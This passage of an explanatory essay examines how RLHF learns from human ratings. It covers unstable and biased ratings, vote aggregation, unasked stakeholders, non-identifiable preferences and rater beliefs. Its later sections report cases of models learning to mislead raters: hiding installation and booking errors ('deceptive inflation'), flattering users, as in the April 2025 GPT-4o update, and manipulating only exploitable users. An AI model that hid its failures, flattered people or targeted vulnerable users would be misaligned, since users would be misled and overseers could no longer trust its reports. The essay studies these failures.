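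The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying if raters are least stable on close calls, which seems likely. Wu didn't test this in the experiment with people.

### Could distress affect ratings?

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove an influence that pushes many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that distress could be such an influence. Some data workers read violent or abusive material for long hours with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this strain may lead raters to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

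If a fraction f of judgements come from distressed raters, and distress raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ (delta), its overall share rises from p₀ to:

p = p₀ + f · δ

In one of their illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 points, so a reply that would have won half the time wins 53% of the time. This shifts the reward gap by only about 0.12, but RLHF can amplify the shift. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a model that would have given two replies equally often would give the comforting one about 77% of the time.

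All these numbers are invented, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements from preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unknown whether the same people also compare chatbot replies under similar conditions. Their most direct prediction is that a rater will like validating replies more as she sees more disturbing material. Companies could test this with their own records, but outsiders can't. A warm tone in a finished assistant wouldn't confirm the idea, since the company may have wanted that tone.

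### When ratings are good evidence

Ratings are still useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other. Someone comparing a working program with a broken one has a more definite basis for judgment than someone scoring a greeting out of 100. Contractors who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its outputs, which would be hard to explain if most choices were made up on the spot.

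An unstable choice can also express a real but weak preference. A rater who picks A over B 75% of the time may do so because A does better on most of the things she cares about. Random utility models handle this case well, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible.

A 75:25 split can have other causes. A rater who always picks the reply on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A appears on the left 75% of the time. Randomizing the positions would show that she has no preference between the replies. Developers can therefore keep the Bradley-Terry model and still check whether a split depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as position or wording.

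### How a reward model combines people who disagree

Even raters with stable preferences can disagree with each other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't available to the reward model, such as her mood, the instructions she received or who she is. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The students' income explains the disagreement, but it isn't included in the reward model's input.

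Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from an old voting rule. With n options, it is equivalent to rank each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others:

B(a) = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of judgements that favour a over b, and the sum runs over all the other options b. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often.

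Suppose a pharmacy's phone assistant reads out instructions for taking medicines. Sixty per cent of patients mildly prefer a fast reading because it saves half a minute. The other 40% can't follow it, and some of them take the wrong dose. If, compared with a normal reading, a fast one is worth 1 to each patient in the majority and −10 to each in the minority, its average value is −3.4. But fast wins a vote between the two speeds by 60 to 40. The gap in reward is 0.41, and with λ at 0.1, training would make the assistant read fast about 98% of the time if it had originally used both speeds equally. The vote and the effect of training would be the same if a fast reading were worth −1,000 to each patient in the minority.

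Now suppose the developer adds a slow reading. The majority prefer fast to normal and normal to slow. The minority prefer normal to slow and slow to fast.

| Reading speed | Wins against fast | Wins against normal | Wins against slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Normal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The normal reading now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind and most patients still prefer fast to normal. The outcome depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include. This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the majority claimed to prefer slow to normal, the average for normal would drop to 40%, and fast would win again. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know that their ratings train the product might.

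These examples assume that people always choose the option they prefer. If they instead choose according to the Boltzmann formula with a reliability of 1, patients who mildly prefer the fast reading pick it 73% of the time, while those who can't follow it almost never do. The fast reading then gets about 44% of the vote against the normal one and loses. How often people choose an option can therefore reveal something about how strongly they prefer it. But people can also be quite sure of a mild preference, and a harm of 10 produces almost the same choices as a harm of 1,000.

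Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover each option's average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it uses. They also showed that the usual method ranks options correctly if, roughly, individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Differences in taste between synonyms might come close to meeting this condition, but an option that is disastrous for a particular group violates it.

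Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using requests designed to trick a model into giving harmful replies. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A version that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range did so 13% of the time, and was only two points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Scoring this way puts replies that some people might strongly reject at a disadvantage. The researchers warn that, taken too far, it would let a few people with extreme views decide what everyone else gets.

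### What complaints add to a vote

Because complaining takes effort, complaints can reveal harms that a vote hides. Suppose 600 of the pharmacy's 1,000 patients prefer the fast reading and the other 400 can't follow it. If the pharmacy uses the fast reading, 10% of the 400 complain, which makes 40 complaints. If it uses the normal reading, 1% of the 600 complain, which makes six. The fast reading would win a vote by 600 to 400, even though it leads to more complaints.

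In this case the complaints point to the better policy only because the complaint rates happen to reflect the harm. Complaint rates also depend on who finds it easy to complain. A patient who can't follow the instructions may not be able to use the complaints menu either. The students in the admissions example may never learn that there was a grant to ask about. A small group with a trivial objection can make far more than its share of complaints. The developer should find out what happened to the patients behind the 40 complaints instead of counting the complaints as votes.

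Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but it would bring back the problem of unstable scores and require the developer to compare one person's 10 with another's. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises the related objection that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

### People who are never asked

Some of the people an assistant affects are neither its raters nor its users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but nobody has asked the writers. Even if every user sincerely agreed and never changed their mind, more data from them would not reveal the writers' objections.

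Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case. For judgements about harm, a developer could recruit the people most likely to suffer it, who may also know most about its effects. When people seriously disagree, the developer could even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. These rules protect people whom a majority would outvote, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, because that can't be determined from the ratings.

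### Are preferences enough?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences contain too little information to be the basis for alignment, even if a developer could measure them perfectly. A ranking doesn't include the reasons behind it. Two users may both prefer a reply that leaves out a grim medical statistic, one because the statistic is irrelevant and the other because it is frightening. If the statistic becomes relevant, the first user may want it and the second still may not. To predict this, an assistant needs to know what each user values, and values such as honesty and health involve much more than a ranking.

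Sometimes people can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not consider them equally good. If a developer forces her to choose, the data will contain a preference she doesn't have. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want.

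Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate these standards. They think RLHF already works partly this way. When a rater says which reply is more truthful, she is applying a standard rather than reporting what she would enjoy, so her choice is evidence about that standard.

The best theoretical defence of preferences comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too. It also requires that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

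U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A system that ranks outcomes in any other way must violate one of these conditions. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and it doesn't apply to people who can't rank their options. But it can be used to answer the pharmacy example. With equal weights, the fast reading scores 6 × 1 − 4 × 10 = −34 for every ten patients, so a system that maximized this sum would reject it. On this view, the mistake was to record only which reading each patient preferred and ignore how much it mattered to her.

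Learning from preferences also has a practical defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work in narrow settings such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people are used to trading cost against quality or time against comfort. For a general assistant, somebody still has to decide what good assistance is, and without evidence of what people prefer, the developer would probably decide alone. A user who objects to an assistant's closing offers may be wrong about what is best for everyone, but a standard that ignored her objection would be harder to justify to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep preferences as evidence of what people value but reject them as the final target.

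## Can preferences be recovered when people err or cannot see everything?

A developer who treats preferences as evidence still has to recover them from what people do. With unlimited data from people who answered honestly and had firm preferences, she could predict exactly how each of them would react in any situation, but she might still be wrong about what they want.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

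Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell noted, but a developer can often narrow them down by observing people in more situations, such as when they read long replies without a closing offer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that more observations can't solve. Suppose people make systematic mistakes, and the observer doesn't know which ones. She then has to infer both what they want and how they err from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's way of acting on her wants as a planner, p, which turns a reward function R into a policy π:

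p(R) = π

A perfectly rational planner produces the best policy for a reward function R, while other planners might produce the policy of someone forgetful or overconfident. Even if the observer knows the person's policy π completely, every reward function remains possible, because for any R there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently and could just possibly have a better one. She calls rather than folding. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, even though they imply opposite preferences.

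Silence is open to the same problem. At least three explanations fit a user who never complains about an assistant's closing offers:

| User | What she wants | How she acts on it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Doesn't mind the offers | Would complain if something bothered her | Keep the offers |
| Too busy | Would prefer no offers | Complains only when it is quick | Drop the offers, or make complaining quicker |
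| Resigned | Would prefer no offers | Thinks nobody reads complaints | Drop the offers, and show that complaints have an effect |

A one-press complaint button might let the developer tell the busy user from the resigned one, but only if she assumes that a busy user who minded would press it. Without an assumption like this, she can always find another explanation that fits the user's behavior.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

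- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much simpler than that, because any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also generate it. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore more complex, though they don't prove it.

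Reversing both the planner and the reward function provably adds almost no complexity in any reasonable programming language. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a user wants accurate answers and is good at getting them, or hates accurate answers and is very bad at avoiding them.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video site to show why the difference between wants and errors matters. Each simulated viewer had five tastes and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that she finished a video was:

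P(finish) = exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

Here d_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and d_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. She benefits only when a video suits her tastes, but the two distances have the same effect on what she watches, so her viewing record can't show which features she values.

In an invented model, a system that knew viewers' tastes and weaknesses and aimed for completed views got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them on average 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that considered only their tastes got them to finish about 46% and left them about 3 points better off. These figures don't estimate the harm done by real sites, but they illustrate how a developer could mistake a weakness for a preference and then exploit it.

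### How people understand each other

People often infer each other's wants correctly from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that people can do so only because they share "normative assumptions", which they didn't derive from observation alone. Some of these assumptions concern which wants are likely, and others concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

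Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. Most people would assume, without noticing, that he is angry and that this isn't a good thing. Programmers can build in such assumptions just as unknowingly when they correct an "obvious" error or label data. An annotator who labels the message "SHORTER" as a complaint relies on her own understanding of people.

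Under the theorem, a developer can therefore learn preferences if she assumes something about human psychology. For example, she might assume that users find it about as easy to report an offer as to report a factual error. A user who often reports errors but never reports offers is then probably not too busy to complain, and probably doesn't think complaints go unread. The user may still mind the offers a little, since errors matter more, but the developer has narrowed the possibilities considerably.

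Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can be recovered with a few minimal assumptions and enough data. They cite a method that starts from the assumption that people are rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

This reply is convincing for ordinary situations, where people have had plenty of practice understanding each other, but it is weaker when the people or situations are unfamiliar. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An assumption that seems obvious to a developer may therefore be wrong about some of her users.

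### When the developer's assumptions are wrong

RLHF makes the strong assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. The developer must also specify which options people were choosing from. If the developer specifies the wrong options, more data can increase confidence in a false conclusion.

Suppose the assistant has a setting that turns off the closing offers, and the developer assumes every user could use it in each conversation. As in the earlier example, a user either minds the offers by 1 or doesn't mind them at all, β is 2 and the effort of changing the setting is 0.5. If a user leaves the offers on in one conversation, the developer's estimate that she minds them falls from 50% to 27%. After five such conversations, it is below 1%. But if she doesn't know the setting exists, she didn't choose to leave the offers on, so her behaviour is no evidence either way and the estimate should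 have stayed at 50%.

A developer can also leave out an option that the user had. For example, a user who closes the window halfway through a reply may have liked it but preferred another assistant's reply in the next tab.

The developer also has to know what people compare when they choose between two clips of behavior. RLHF usually assumes that they compare the total reward in each clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) contrast this with comparing regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

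Suppose a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal five moves away. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In another, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total, but the car is now eight moves from the goal and can finish with at most 40 points, compared with 45 for the second. A person who judges the decisions will prefer the second clip. A developer who assumes that she compared the totals will conclude that she dislikes coins, because the totals differ only by the coin.

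Earlier research had found that regret matched people's choices better. Instead of changing the formula, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit whichever formula the developer uses. They tested three approaches:

- Showing people each clip's total reward or regret brought their choices close to the intended formula. But this works only if the researchers already know the reward function, so a developer can't use it to discover what people want.
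- Training people to judge by the intended formula also worked well. When people had to apply their training to a new task, however, their choices failed to fit one of the formulas, possibly because they were tired.
- Changing the wording of the question was the easiest approach, but it had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings.

The researchers aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They can check this in a game with known rewards. With a chat assistant, nobody has an independent record of what users want, so it would be hard to tell whether a new question had revealed their preferences more accurately or only changed their answers. The choice of formula also matters less for chat, where raters usually compare single replies, but it will matter more as developers collect judgements of agents' work on long tasks.

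### What raters believe a system can do

A person who judges a system's decisions also has to consider what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car follows her preference but sometimes swerves, it will eventually drive off the cliff.

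A similar problem could arise with a coding assistant. A rater may prefer a plan that edits a live database directly over one that copies it first, because she assumes the assistant won't make a mistake.

Dandekar and colleagues derived a limit on how much such a false belief can cost. Suppose the rater misjudges the long-term value of an action by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best training. If every comparison covers a single step, and training follows the rater's preferences exactly, then:

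loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to later rewards. The loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement if γ is 0.9, and up to a hundred times if γ is 0.99. In the worst case, small errors in a rater's beliefs can therefore lead to large losses when consequences build up over a long task.

The researchers then simulated raters who were wrong about how often an agent moved at random in a small world with cliffs. For three of the four rates of random movement they tried, the agent's average return was highest when the rater's belief was correct. For example, when half of the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who expected no random moves. The exception was a rate of 10%, where the agent did better with raters who expected no random moves than with raters who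 knew the true rate.

They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, and each pair had a faster drive and a more cautious one. After the researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen safe driving.

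The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers also analysed only answers that participants were extremely confident about. This is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can affect ratings, but not that they usually have a large effect. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves.

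### Judging work that the rater cannot see

A rater may fully understand a system's abilities and still not know what it did in a particular case. For example, an assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a system learns from RLHF in this situation.

They assume that the rater sees a record, o, of what happened, s. The record may fit several courses of events, so she forms a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each one is. She is Boltzmann-rational, but she compares how good she expects the outcomes to be, since she can't see how good they are. If the developer assumes that she saw everything, and each course of events always produces the same record, RLHF learns this score:

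G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

G is the true value of a course of events, and the sum runs over every course she considers possible. Training then favours whatever looks best to her.

In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation works half the time. Installing only the first is worth 1 point. Trying both is worth 11 points in total if the second works and −4 if it fails. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure is worth 1 point less than a visible one. When the record shows nothing about the second installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

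| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the second installation | 1 | −2 |
| Tries it and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries it and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest attempt is best, but under RLHF the assistant learns to hide its errors. A hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the rater, who thinks the assistant may have skipped the step. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these numbers, the assistant learns to show its errors only if the rater is at least 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The assistant can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces the behaviour that gets better ratings.

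Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long report that the rater would rather not read. The installation works half the time, and an attempt is worth 2 on average without the report and 1.5 with it. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, she values the quiet attempt at −0.25 and the reported one at its true value of 1.5. The assistant therefore learns to write the long report, giving up some value to make its work look better, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If the same rater were 90% sure that silence meant success, the assistant would learn to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway.

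The researchers proved that if RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and no truly best policy looks best to the rater, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same record. The problem also affects DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see by modeling her beliefs. This helps in some cases. In four tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

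Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to recover her preferences. In the first example, a successful second installation produces the same record whether or not the assistant added the command that hides errors. The rater's choices can therefore reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success. If she considers them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits her choices as well as 0 without the command and 20 with it. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would again learn to use the command. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the rater can't tell the two kinds of success apart.

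Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, so that a perfect model of a rater's beliefs would identify her values, sufficiently small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred values. They also cite Skalse and Abate for the general point that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about rewards. The developer still has to learn what each rater believes, which may be as hard as learning what she wants.

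### Models that convinced people of wrong answers

Raters can also miss mistakes in work they can see, if they don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They saw two possible answers and an argument for the one the model had chosen. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

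For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on judgements of the same task, and another with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests themselves. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed people's judgements considerably:

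| Training | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented evidence that people found more convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

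Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their typical length. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it.

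Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passages to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

They attribute the original result to the missing text. When they removed the text again in a follow-up test while keeping the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason training lowered its accuracy in the original setup.

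In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long text is common in RLHF software. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. This is a reasonable situation to study, but their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

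The programming result is less vulnerable to these criticisms. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat any of the tests with people. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In their experiment, restoring the full passages accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, so a developer can weaken that incentive by ensuring that the person or model judging an answer can check it.

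## What happens when a model is trained to win good reactions?

A thumbs-up is evidence of a good reply only if good replies get one more often than bad replies do, and training a model to win thumbs-up can shrink that difference. Suppose a travel assistant succeeds in half of the bookings it attempts and reports each result truthfully. Users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when told the booking worked and 10% of the time when told it failed. A thumbs-up then raises the probability that the booking worked from 50% to 89%. If the assistant learns to report every booking as a success, and users find out only after rating the conversation, the share of conversations with a thumbs-up rises from 45% to 80%. But the assistant still completes only half of its bookings, and a thumbs-up is no longer evidence that a booking worked.

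A developer who only studies reactions can use them to judge how good a behaviour was. Once she trains a model on them, the model is rewarded for getting better reactions, and behaving better is only one way to do that. It can also hide mistakes where people can't see them, flatter people so they mind the mistakes less, or change what people want. Cursor's Composer avoided penalties by producing broken tool calls, which kept its failures out of the data.

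Flattery is one form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI started withdrawing a ChatGPT update because it was sycophantic, four days after the release began.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained updates to the model with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The April update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

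The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

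The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

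OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May was more cautious, offering an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

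Adding a new signal can weaken the influence of an old one, even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. If both signals have a weight of 1, the candid reply leads by 0.4. If the developer doubles the weight on thumbs, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, that doubling would raise the best policy's share of flattering replies from 2% to 88%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't identify its primary signal or give any weights.

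The A/B tests were also a poor check on this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among the measures it uses in such tests. If a model has learned to win thumbs-up for the wrong reasons, a test that counts thumbs-up will make it look better.

The episode is strong evidence that users' ratings can favour a model that its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't report how the update would have behaved without that signal. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

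### Do people rate flattery highly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

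In this live chat, people rated the approving chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have realized it was flattering them.

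These experiments compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether people prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They told one to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers also described the same conflicts from each person's side and counted how often a version told both people that they weren't at fault.

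| Version | Accuracy after the user pushed back | Told both sides they weren't at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% |

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, and the ordinary version 4.4 and 4.3. They also rated the accuracy-first version the least respectful. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Training on these ratings would therefore push a candid model towards the ordinary version's level of agreeableness, but little further.

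In this comparison, the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed with them, not the disagreement itself. The researchers also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so we can't conclude that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions of the assistant.

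In another experiment, strong flattery lowered ratings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote five levels of replies to people in conflicts, from critical to gushing, and collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the replies became flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed a similar pattern, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again for the most gushing replies.

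Differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Yu and Rau's participants read about other people's conflicts, and flattery is easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else. The questionnaire also asked whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made participants suspicious. Together, the three studies suggest that people give lower ratings to flattery they notice but often reward approval they take for an honest opinion. Training on ratings would then favour agreement that is hard to recognize as flattery.

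### Learning which users to exploit

An average rating can hide the fact that a model treats different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' reactions could produce this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO and then collected new conversations. They used four settings:

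| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes support | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

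In the booking setting, users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The last tactic is particularly hard to catch because a user who decides not to travel never discovers that the booking failed, and may be grateful for the advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

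At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for bookings, since no user could see the tool fail, but not for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful plans in conversations with those users and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else.

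Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, while the other 98% give one only for good advice. A model that always gives good advice pleases 98% of users, and one that always gives encouragement pleases 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the response it rewards and please everyone. Training therefore rewards the model for distinguishing between them, although this raises the average rating by only 2 percentage points and most users see nothing wrong.

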